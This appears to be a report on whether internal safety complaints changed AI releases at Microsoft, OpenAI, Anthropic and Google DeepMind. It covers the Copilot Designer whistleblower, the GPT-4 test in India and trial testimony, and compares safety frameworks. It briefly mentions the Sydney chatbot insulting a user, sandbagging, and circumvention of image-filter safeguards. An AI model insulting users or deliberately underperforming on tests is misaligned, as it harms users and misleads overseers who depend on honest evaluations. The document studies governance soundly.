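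Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI overall. The cut therefore doesn't prove that Microsoft stopped checking its products. But former members of the team said that product designers often couldn't see how those rules applied to their work, and that explaining this had been the team's job.

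The team gave one of its last warnings in 2022, when Microsoft was preparing Bing Image Creator, a tool that used OpenAI's DALL-E model to make pictures from written requests. The team found that typing an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, could produce images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. In a memo, it suggested that Microsoft block the names of living artists or create a marketplace that would show an artist's work to people who searched for their name. The team argued partly that the tool would damage Microsoft's brand, which fits research findings that ethics staff present their concerns as business problems.

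Employees say that Microsoft adopted neither suggestion and launched the tool in a few countries anyway. Microsoft says it modified the tool before launch to address concerns in the memo. Both claims could be true, because Microsoft could have made some other change. If it did, the memo altered the safeguards at launch, which would be a modest success. But Platformer didn't report what the modification was, so outsiders can't check whether it helped the artists.

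### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Microsoft later renamed the image tool Designer, also known as Copilot Designer. By late 2023 it ran on DALL-E 3, a newer OpenAI model. Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, didn't work on the product but tested it in his spare time. He decided it was unsafe and spent three months trying to get someone to act. The table is based on his account in GeekWire and the later report by O'Brien (2024), *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*.

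| Date | What Jones did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2023 | Told his managers about a flaw in DALL-E 3, then reported it to an internal security desk | The desk closed the case that day and sent him to OpenAI's website |
| 9 December | Reported the flaw to OpenAI | OpenAI says it investigated at once; Jones says he got no reply |
| 14 December | Posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model | His manager told him that Microsoft's lawyers demanded he delete it, and he did |
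| 30 January 2024 | Wrote to members of Congress and Washington state's attorney general | Microsoft and OpenAI said his technique did not bypass their safety filters |
| 6 March | Wrote to Microsoft's board and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection regulator | Microsoft had blocked some of the prompts by 8 March |

The first reply shows how a reporting channel can send a complaint to the wrong team. The security desk looked for threats to Microsoft's own network and accounts, found none and closed the case. That may have followed the desk's rules, but nobody there was responsible for deciding whether an image generator was safe to offer the public. Jones says he also contacted the Office of Responsible AI and spoke to Copilot Designer's senior managers, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). If so, his complaint eventually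 reached people with some control over the product.

The companies' denial doesn't resolve much either, because it concerned Jones's first complaint, about a way of getting round the safety filters. Microsoft and OpenAI may have been right that the method didn't work, but his letters in March described a different problem that required no trick. If a user typed only "car accident", the tool sometimes added a sexualised image of a woman. Jones said he had found more than 200 concerning images. WHDH reported that he asked Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, or at least to market it only to adults.

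Two days after he sent the letters, the tool was blocking prompts such as "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", which had produced some of the images in a CNBC report about his findings. Stuff (2024) tried them and confirmed that they no longer worked. The tool also blocked requests for images of children playing assassins with assault rifles, and warned users that they could be suspended for repeated violations. But "car accident" could still produce violent images, and the tool still drew Elsa, from Disney's *Frozen*, in front of wrecked buildings, according to Neowin.

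Jones's work almost certainly contributed to the fix, because Microsoft blocked prompts that he had shown to CNBC. It's much less likely that his internal complaint alone would have been enough, because he had been complaining since December and the prompts still worked when CNBC published its report. Microsoft had also tightened the same tool in January, after reporters linked it to fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift*. Jones said this was the kind of abuse he had warned about, but the press coverage explains that fix at least as well as his warning does.

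The March fix only partly passes the match test, because Microsoft dealt with some of Jones's examples but left the general problem unfixed. Suppose a tester tries 100 harmless prompts and 20 of them produce disturbing images. She reports five of the 20 to her managers, who block them. When she tries those five again, the problem seems to be fixed. But 15 of the other 95 prompts still produce disturbing images, so the failure rate has fallen only from 20% to about 16%. Someone has to try prompts that weren't in the complaint to find out whether the company has fixed the underlying fault.

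Blocking prompts also works poorly when a tool adds harmful content to innocent requests. Microsoft could hardly ban every innocent phrase, so it needed to change the model or check the pictures before users saw them. Jones told O'Brien that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of the problems, even though both products used DALL-E 3, so better checks seem to have been possible.

Blocking prompts added a safeguard, so Microsoft did technically change the terms of release. But Jones was challenging a bigger decision, to keep offering the tool to the public and marketing it as suitable for children. Microsoft left the tool on the market, and reports of the fix mention no new age limit. The fix probably had little downside for Microsoft, apart from annoying users who had legitimate reasons to want images about abortion politics.

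Google went further in February 2024, when it responded to a public backlash by quickly pausing its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate images of people. Gemini had produced historically inaccurate pictures, including people of colour when a user asked for a German soldier from 1943. Jones said he wanted similar action from Microsoft's board.

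## 2022 to 2024: OpenAI's release board, its resignations and its new committee

Jones could not persuade Microsoft to withdraw an image tool that customers were already using. Microsoft and OpenAI jointly ran the Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to look for problems in their most capable models before launch. In 2026 a former OpenAI employee testified that one launch had gone ahead without the board's review, and a former executive described a dispute over whether another model could skip it.

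### A board shared by two companies

Microsoft (2023) described the board to the British government before that year's AI Safety Summit. Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on capability thresholds. When a model reached one, the board reviewed it before either company first released it or built it into another product. The review included finding out what the model could do. Microsoft says the companies set up this process in 2021, before any law required it, and used it for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

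Covering products built on a model as well as the model itself made sense, because a model that behaves well in ChatGPT can still behave badly in a search engine, where it has different instructions and reads whatever web pages the search returns.

The thresholds only determined when the board had to review a model. The board controlled releases only if it could also block them, and the evidence that it could is indirect. Executives at OpenAI gave conflicting accounts of whether a new model had to go through the board, and they would have had little reason to care if the review could never delay a launch. But a review can delay a launch just by taking time, even if the board has no power to refuse it.

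OpenAI and Microsoft shared the board, but each company ran its own products. If Microsoft launched a product without waiting for the board's review, OpenAI's safety staff could do little except complain to Microsoft, which was both a partner and a major investor in OpenAI.

### What the Musk trial can establish

Much of the evidence about the board comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk filed in 2024. Musk co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its early years. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of turning a charity into a business without his knowledge. The trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to LatestLY's *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom over Elon Musk's Trial*. Musk's lawyers still called witnesses who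 talked about safety reviews, because they wanted to show that OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

Musk lost on 18 May because he had sued too late. The nine advisory jurors deliberated for only two hours, and the judge accepted their verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury did not rule on the merits of his complaint (Fortune, 2026), so the verdict neither confirms nor refutes what the witnesses said about safety.

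Their testimony is still better evidence than an anonymous leak, because they spoke under oath and OpenAI's lawyers could challenge them. But Musk owns a competing AI company, and his lawyers had a strong incentive to choose witnesses and questions that would make Altman look bad. The lawyers also made their own accusations, which are not evidence unless a witness or document supports them.

### The GPT-4 test in India

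Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she conceded that the model did not present a huge risk, but she worried about the precedent because she wanted OpenAI to have reliable safety processes as the technology became more powerful.

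The precedent could matter even if the model was harmless. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that executives skip the review whenever a model looks safe to them, and that they recognise nine in ten dangerous models. If the company builds five dangerous models over several years, there is about a 41% chance that it will release at least one without a review. Each harmless launch without a review makes skipping reviews look more reasonable, because nothing goes wrong until the executives misjudge a dangerous model.

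Some evidence from the time suggests that Microsoft's testing in India went badly. On 23 November 2022, a user named Deepa Gupta wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they resembled those that the journalist Kevin Roose and others got from the new Bing the following February. Microsoft then confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. Gupta may not have been talking to the version of GPT-4 that Campbell described, though, since Microsoft could have tested several models under that name.

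The board might have missed this problem anyway if its review had concentrated on what GPT-4 could do, because a chatbot doesn't need any new capability to insult its users. But Microsoft had Gupta's complaint almost three months before Roose's conversation went viral. If anyone at Microsoft acted on it, they didn't fix the general fault. Semafor reported that Microsoft did not initially reveal that it had tested the chatbot in India, or what it might have learned from users there.

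OpenAI warned Microsoft to move slowly in adding GPT-4 to Bing because it might take time to reduce the inaccurate and strange responses, but Microsoft went ahead, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023). The warning went from one company to another, so it isn't strictly an internal safety complaint, but OpenAI knew the model best and still couldn't get its partner to wait. Microsoft did start with a limited set of users, though that may have been routine, as with Bard's waiting list.

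The Journal's account concerns Bing in general, not the test in India. Still, it makes it harder to treat the India episode as proof that OpenAI's managers didn't care about safety, because Microsoft launched the product. Under cross-examination by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell said that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's company. Her opinion has no bearing on whether the launch in India came before the review.

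### GPT-4 Turbo and the disputed exemption

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, gave evidence about a second model in a video deposition shown at the trial. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided the new model didn't need to go through the safety board. A lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, and she answered "no".

Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer. She testified that what Kwon said and what Altman said "were not the same thing", according to Exame's *Ex-CTO da OpenAI diz em tribunal que Sam Altman mentiu* (2026), which reported her words in Portuguese. Her testimony is direct evidence that the two accounts conflicted, because she heard both, but it's weaker evidence that Altman lied, because she couldn't know what he believed. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, describes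 her answer as a statement of her own understanding. Altman could have misremembered a conversation with Kwon, or taken a tentative answer as a final one.

Exame's report doesn't name the model or state whether the board eventually reviewed it. Murati's testimony is consistent with either outcome. Her check may have led OpenAI to send the model to the board, in which case an executive's private doubt restored a safeguard before launch and the case would be a success for internal warnings. OpenAI may also have released it without that review, in which case she discovered the problem but failed to fix it.

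Musk's lawyer Steven Molo accused Altman of releasing GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, without a safety review and of falsely telling others that it didn't need one, according to Piedmont Exedra. Molo put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour as an expert on how charities should be run. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

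Schizer's job was to assume that Molo's facts were true and give an opinion about them. He did not witness any launch, so his answer adds no evidence that OpenAI skipped a review of GPT-4 Turbo. Murati's account is similar enough to Molo's accusation that both may concern the same model, but her reported testimony supports only the part about what Altman told her.

Altman testified on 12 May that he disagreed with the testimony depicting him as dishonest, and added, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). This general denial doesn't explain why his account differed from Kwon's. Murati said her criticism of Altman was "completely management related". She complained that he made her job harder, and did not claim that the model was dangerous.

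Murati's experience shows how much can depend on the seniority of the person who has doubts. She was senior enough to ask the company's top lawyer directly whether the chief executive was right. An engineer two or three levels down, told that the legal department had approved an exemption, would probably have believed it.

### What the directors knew in November 2023

OpenAI's board of directors was the only body that could overrule Altman. It fired him in November 2023, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but he returned within days.

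Two of the directors who voted to fire Altman gave video testimony at the trial. One of them, Helen Toner, said the decision had "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. She said the process started when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, came to her with his own concerns. Sutskever confirmed in court that he had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another.

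Tasha McCauley said the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and she testified that senior managers had also brought concerns about Altman to the board. She had joined the board in 2018 believing that OpenAI's structure would help it resist pressure from investors, but the structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the directors informed.

Witnesses said OpenAI had launched products without proper safety reviews or without the board's knowledge, according to a Sarkariforms page that appears to copy a Business Insider article. If directors learned of a launch only afterwards, they could not have acted on a complaint in time to change it. They might have been able to withdraw the product, but that is much harder once people are using it and competitors have seen it.

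Toner and McCauley explained Altman's firing mainly by their loss of trust in him, and neither is reported to have said that the board was trying to stop a particular model. The firing is connected to releases indirectly. The directors depended on Altman to tell them what OpenAI was about to launch and whether anyone had reviewed it, so they couldn't do their job if they couldn't believe him.

The crisis also showed how hard it was for the board to use its power. Investors and employees pushed for Altman's return. Sutskever signed a letter supporting his reinstatement, and testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. Toner and McCauley lost their seats. The directors still had formal authority over the chief executive, but future directors would know that they could lose their seats for using it.

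Campbell, then an employee at OpenAI, worried that the newly arrived directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. The new board later gave a committee of directors the job of overseeing releases, which the old board had not done.

### A week to test GPT-4o

Before that committee existed, OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 after one week of safety testing that some of its staff considered rushed. In response to their complaint, a company representative told reporters that he had seen in April that the schedule would be tight and had agreed on a "fallback plan" with Murati and other leaders, according to Sun Journal. Under this plan, OpenAI would launch an earlier, already-tested version of GPT-4o if the tests turned up anything alarming.

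The team also rehearsed the tests for a few weeks before the launch so it could start as soon as the final model was ready. It booked human evaluators in several cities, which the representative said cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also gave advance warning to OpenAI's recently created Safety Advisory Group.

If this account is right, OpenAI's leaders were prepared to change what they released. Their plan to ship an older, weaker version was a real concession, and they made it before they knew the results. Rehearsals can also save a lot of time, because testers can find problems with their software before the test week begins.

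But the plan protected the launch date, which the staff had complained about. It would work well if the tests gave a clear result, such as a model readily explaining how to make a nerve agent, but badly if a tester noticed something odd in two of 50 conversations on the sixth day and needed another two weeks to find out whether it mattered. She would have to call her result alarming before she was sure, or let the launch go ahead. Extra evaluators wouldn't help much, because some problems only show up when people use a model for a long time.

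OpenAI launched GPT-4o on schedule. It published the system card, the public report on the model's safety tests, in August 2024, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*. Outsiders therefore had to wait about three months after the launch to judge whether a week of testing had been enough.

### The resignations and the closed teams

Sutskever left OpenAI the same month, and Jan Leike, a safety researcher, followed soon after. They had helped lead the Superalignment team, which worked on how to keep very capable AI systems under human control. Leike wrote that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* (2024). Several other employees who worked on safety, policy or governance left in those months.

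Leike's accusation was about OpenAI's priorities in general, though it is easy to connect with the hurried testing of GPT-4o. Because it was so broad, it is hard to say what response would have matched it. OpenAI could have moved a launch date, hired more researchers or given safety staff more authority, and any of these might or might not have satisfied him.

Fortune (2024) reported in May that OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment team and moved the remaining members into other research groups. According to Piedmont Exedra's summary, Campbell testified that the team ended in late 2024, but Fortune's date is more likely to be right because its report was published at the time.

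In late 2024, OpenAI told Campbell that it was dissolving her team, AGI Readiness. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match or surpass people at most tasks. The team studied the risks of such systems and was especially concerned that a few companies might come to control most of the world's AI capability. OpenAI let the team's members look for other jobs in the company, but Campbell saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, and she left. She told the court that OpenAI would find it difficult to achieve its mission without that kind of work.

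OpenAI's lawyers asked Campbell whether she understood how much computing power AI development required, since OpenAI was getting that power through its deals with Microsoft. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". They disagreed partly about whether OpenAI could make AI safe without being one of the companies that built the most powerful models. If it couldn't, money spent on products was also money spent on safety, and Leike's contrast between the two was too simple.

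These closures are hard to link to any particular launch. Neither team's main job was to test models before release, so OpenAI could have closed both and still run the same checks on its next model. The effect on complaints may have been larger. Someone who works on how AI could escape human control is more likely than most to notice a worrying sign in a new model, and has colleagues who will take it seriously. If she moves to a product team, she may be the only person on it who sees a problem, and if she resigns, she can no longer complain internally.

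### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, soon after the news that it had dissolved its Superalignment team. OpenAI said the committee would advise the full board on critical safety decisions, beginning with a 90-day review of the company's safeguards. In the same announcement, the company said it had recently begun training its next frontier model.

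The timing suggests that the resignations contributed to the committee's creation. But OpenAI was also about to produce a more powerful model and was getting a lot of bad press, and either could have led to a new committee without Leike's resignation. The committee was a weak response to his complaint. Altman, the chief executive, was a member, along with three other directors and several company insiders, so he was helping to review the safeguards on his own launches. The committee could only make recommendations, and OpenAI had already started training the next model when the committee's 90-day review began.

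In September 2024, OpenAI made the committee an independent committee of the board, with the computer scientist Zico Kolter as chair, to oversee safety in both the development and the release of models, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices*. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, an entrepreneur who had been on OpenAI's board since 2018; Paul Nakasone, a former US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer. Altman was no longer a member.

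heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body* questioned how independent the committee could be when all its members also sat on OpenAI's board. They were independent of the managers who run the company, which is what matters most if an employee's complaint is about those managers. They were not independent of OpenAI itself, and as directors they also had to think about whether the company would succeed.

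In early 2025 OpenAI described the committee's powers more clearly. The committee oversees the company's most important launches and can hold a model back until its safety concerns are resolved. Because the delay has no fixed end, it can amount to a cancellation. This power is also much easier to use than the one the directors relied on in 2023, because the committee can delay one model for a month without firing the chief executive and risking the company's collapse.

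The committee comes closer to being a release gate than the Safety Advisory Group, which can only advise. Whether it works as one in practice depends on whether OpenAI must wait for its approval or may launch unless the committee objects. The difference matters most when the directors are busy or badly informed, because a model they haven't looked at would stay unreleased under the first rule but could launch under the second.

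The committee also has the problem that McCauley described. Its members don't run the tests, so they depend on managers to tell them the results and whether any staff disagree. A direct line from employees to Kolter would help, because a tester could then reach him even if her manager thought her concern was unimportant.

The committee might not have prevented the episode in India either, because it oversees OpenAI's major releases and Microsoft launched that version of GPT-4 in its own product. To cover such launches, OpenAI would have to make its partners wait for the committee's review too, or withhold a model from them until the review was finished.

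The committee's members reportedly reviewed o1, a model designed to reason at length before answering, before OpenAI released it in September 2024. That is weak evidence that the committee matters, because directors who approved everything would have approved o1, but so would directors who were ready to stop a dangerous model, if they thought o1 was safe. A case in which the committee delayed a launch that managers wanted would be more informative.

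OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a major model, because of safety concerns, but the committee's role in that decision is unclear. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* describes the delay as OpenAI's own choice, and Jain attributed it to the model's test results. The committee could have demanded the delay, agreed with it or only heard about it afterwards. Unless OpenAI publishes the committee's decisions or a member describes them, outsiders can't tell a delay that the directors imposed from one that managers chose. They would also miss any case in which managers fixed a model early because they expected the committee to object.

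## 2023 to 2026: written safety frameworks and who can overrule them

Since 2023 the leading developers have tried to say in advance what would stop a launch. They do this in *safety frameworks*, published rules that link what a model can do to the safeguards it needs. These rules could make a committee's decisions easier for outsiders to judge, and an employee can cite them instead of relying on a sympathetic manager. But the company still writes the rules, decides whether they apply and can change them later.

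### How a rule turns a worry into a decision

A framework needs a named risk, a capability threshold, a test, a required safeguard and someone who signs off. The table shows these parts in OpenAI's 2025 rule on biological and chemical weapons, and how a complaint can fail at each one.

| Part | OpenAI's rule | How a complaint can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Named risk | Terrorists attack with a known biological or chemical weapon | OpenAI doesn't track the risk |
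| Threshold | The model gives a novice meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021 | The model is worrying but falls short |
| Test | Questions on five stages, from having the idea to releasing the weapon | The questions miss what the employee saw |
| Safeguard | Refusals, monitoring, or limits on who gets access | Managers think the existing safeguards are enough |
| Signature | The chief executive or a delegate decides | That person accepts the remaining risk |

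Suppose a tester notices that a model can explain to a beginner why an attempt to grow a dangerous microbe failed, even though the model scored low on automated tests. Her complaint fits a named risk and a threshold, so the Safety Advisory Group has a reason to order a closer study. If she instead notices that the model is good at persuading voters of false claims, she can't cite a threshold, because OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025.

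OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. These criteria keep the list short, but they can exclude unfamiliar problems that employees notice before anyone has built a test for them, and a harm that spreads slowly may never qualify. OpenAI also keeps a second list of risks it is still studying, such as *sandbagging*, when a model does worse on a test than it could. A complaint about one of these risks can change how OpenAI tests a model or which safeguards it adds, but several of the planned responses apply only once the model is dangerous in one of the tracked ways.

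### OpenAI's framework in 2023 and 2025

OpenAI published the first version of its framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023, a month after the board fired and rehired Altman. Staff rated each risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after adding safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if every risk was medium or lower after safeguards, and could develop it further only if every risk was high or lower.

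| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked risks | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Launch rule | No risk above "medium" after safeguards | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| What directors receive | A monthly report, and documents they don't have to ask for | A view of the process, and reports if they require them |
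| Outside checks | Independent audits of the test results | Outside testing when OpenAI thinks a launch needs it and it is feasible |
| Emergency drills | At least once a year | A lower priority than continuous attempts to break the safeguards |

OpenAI illustrated its 2023 rules with a hypothetical model rated high risk for persuasion. In the example, the preparedness team reports the rating, the advisory group recommends safeguards, the executives agree, and the model launches only after the risk has fallen to medium. Under the 2025 rules, the same finding would not start that process.

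The persuasion threshold was never easy to reach, but it gave worried employees a written standard to cite when objecting to a release. OpenAI (2023) defined a high rating as matching the persuasive power of a "country-wide change agent", someone able to sway an election. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI argued that persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need solutions across society. It still bans the use of its products for political manipulation and investigates misuse. This is a reasonable way to catch propagandists, whose plans no test before launch could reveal, but it doesn't help an employee who thinks the model shouldn't launch, because the investigations start only when people are already using it.

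The new launch rule is harder to assess. OpenAI previously measured safeguards by rerunning the capability tests on the protected model, an approach it now calls flawed. It had good reason to examine each safeguard directly, because a model might refuse every question in such a test and still give in to a cleverer user. But an employee could check a rating of "medium" against a written definition, and she can't do that with "sufficiently minimize". In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch found the new version clearer and welcomed its attention to models that might misbehave inside the company. But ailabwatch objected that OpenAI didn't say how sure it had to be that the safeguards worked, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

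The 2025 revision left the advisory group, the chief executive and the board with the same powers over a launch that they had in 2023. Safety staff had never had a veto. The revision added oversight by the directors' Safety and Security Committee, but it dropped the promise of monthly reports to the directors. That loss matters because the former directors' testimony showed how much a board depends on what managers choose to tell it.

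The 2023 rules also gave the preparedness team specific duties, including the monthly report. The 2025 rules don't assign those duties to any named team. The dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026 therefore matters less than it seems, because disbanding it would not have broken the company's written rules.

At least one revision strengthened the framework. In 2023, one way for a model to reach the critical level in cybersecurity was to find and exploit unknown flaws across all software projects. In 2025, OpenAI made this criterion easier to meet by changing it to "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI used almost the same words in *Path to Astra* when it gave GPT-6 Astra its first critical rating in September 2026. Under the old wording, OpenAI might have had grounds to rate the model lower.

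OpenAI had expected to update the framework again before any model became that capable. It was still rewriting the document two weeks before it announced Astra's rating, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In November OpenAI said that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it is released to the public. It added that its conclusions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so it is unclear whether the group sees every case.

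### What happens if a rival is less careful

The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with high or critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then meet three conditions:

- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges that it is making the change
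- its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support that claim

Suppose a rival's model gives beginners useful help with a biological weapon and blocks 80% of dangerous requests, while OpenAI's equally capable model blocks 99%. OpenAI could lower its block rate to 90%, which would annoy fewer legitimate scientists, and argue that a terrorist would use the rival's model instead.

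The argument is weaker if the terrorist can't easily get the rival's model, or if the two models together can do something that neither can do alone. The rival might also fix its safeguards a month later, and OpenAI doesn't say that it would then restore its own. The second condition gives employees some protection, because managers can't quietly tell a tester that the standard she is quoting no longer applies. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the new version appeared shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

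Rivals can affect a launch even if OpenAI never invokes this clause, because the advisory group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. An employee who complains that a safeguard is weak may therefore hear that similar models are already available elsewhere. OpenAI doesn't have to announce that this comparison determined a decision, so the public may never find out.

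### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, three months before OpenAI's first framework. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, with stricter protections for more dangerous models. Anthropic said it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models became more capable than its protections could handle, according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

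Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decisions. Staff could report a suspected breach to that officer anonymously, and Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation. Complaints about the officer's own conduct could go to the board. This process suited an employee who thought Anthropic had skipped a required test, but it was less useful to one who thought the required tests were too easy, because the company would not have broken any rule.

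That month Anthropic also disclosed its own lapses. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and some tests had left out standard techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as asking it to reason step by step. The company said these lapses posed little risk. The second lapse was more serious in principle, since a test that understates what a model can do may leave it with too few safeguards. Anthropic did not say that an employee had reported the problems or that it had changed any release, so the disclosure doesn't show that internal complaints affect releases.

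The policy affected at least one launch. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 protections because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. But shortly before the launch, the company narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. An employee who objected that the company was not ready for that threat could no longer have cited the standard.

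Anthropic made a bigger change on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy dropped the promise to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It would still consider delaying a dangerous model if it were clearly ahead of its competitors, but it no longer promises to stop while they continue.

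Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also reported that its safeguards had improved under the old policy and that other developers had adopted frameworks. But it said the policy had not produced agreement on how dangerous particular models were, and that governments had acted slowly. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

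thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts some of these achievements but thinks Anthropic is now "basically giving up on hard commitments". On this view, the company will decide for itself whether its own arguments for a release are reasonable, and it had already changed its requirements when they were inconvenient. The objection has some force even if Anthropic is right about its competitors. A company that expects a race can say so before it makes a promise, and Anthropic made the promise when it already had competitors.

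Some people had relied on that promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee's personal defence of the change, concedes that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. One commenter replied that Anthropic staff had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding and that he should hold the company to it. If he is right, many employees believed in a constraint that their executives could remove, and that belief may have made them less worried about working on more powerful models.

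Anthropic replaced the old commitments with regular risk reports and a public list of goals. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), one goal was to build an internal system that could get past the company's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic finished in October 2026, ahead of its 1 January 2027 deadline. The work was useful, and outsiders could compare the result with the target. But Anthropic calls these goals rather than hard commitments, so missing one wouldn't stop a launch.

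There is no public record of Anthropic pausing training under the old pledge. Nine months after dropping it, the company paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, so the pledge evidently wasn't necessary for a pause. But under the pledge, employees could demand a pause just by showing that the required safeguards were missing. Now they have to persuade executives that the benefits of stopping outweigh the drawbacks.

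### Google DeepMind and the missing model card

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It sets *critical capability levels*, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protections, and earlier warning thresholds that give staff time to prepare. Under a February 2025 revision, a model that had reached one of these levels could become generally available only after a corporate governance body, controlled by Google's own executives, had approved a safety case for it.

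On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, the document where a developer reports its safety tests. Google said the release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. It published a short card about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. In August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking the transparency commitments it had made at an AI summit in Seoul the year before. Google said it was keeping its public commitments.

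The delay shows that a company can give a model to the public while calling it an experiment, and postpone the paperwork that would let anyone check its decision, though it doesn't show that Google skipped the tests. Users had the model for weeks before they could read any of its safety results. In a later technical report, Google said the model had crossed the early warning threshold for cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level. The public criticism came from outsiders and was about the documents, and Google did not withdraw the model.

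An employee's chances of changing a release also depend on where she works. In September 2025, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. A tester with evidence that a model could change people's beliefs on a large scale could then have cited a threshold at Google DeepMind but not at OpenAI.

### Claude Mythos Preview, a limit without a known complaint

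In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the general public. Tests had shown that the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave a limited group of organisations access to it so they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools.

This did change who got the model, and Anthropic gave up sales to ordinary customers. But there is no public evidence that an employee had to complain first. Routine test findings seem to have been enough. Safety may not have been the only reason, since a limited launch could also bring good publicity and reduce the computing power needed.

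Anthropic also said that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction, so its executives went beyond their written rules. Executives elsewhere have used their discretion to accept risks that reviewers wanted to avoid. Such discretion can protect the public, but employees can't rely on executives to use it that way.

As with GPT-6.1 Astra, a complaint made alongside such results might have added nothing. Complaints may still have played a part earlier. Someone had to decide that a model's hacking skills were worth testing, and a routine test may exist because an employee once insisted on it. A complaint that led to a permanent test could influence every later launch without appearing in the records of any of them.

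### What California and the European Union can enforce

Until recently, a company that broke its own framework faced little more than embarrassment. Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has required large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it, to report on their risk assessments when they release a new model, and to explain any important change to the framework within 30 days. It also protects some employees who report dangers.

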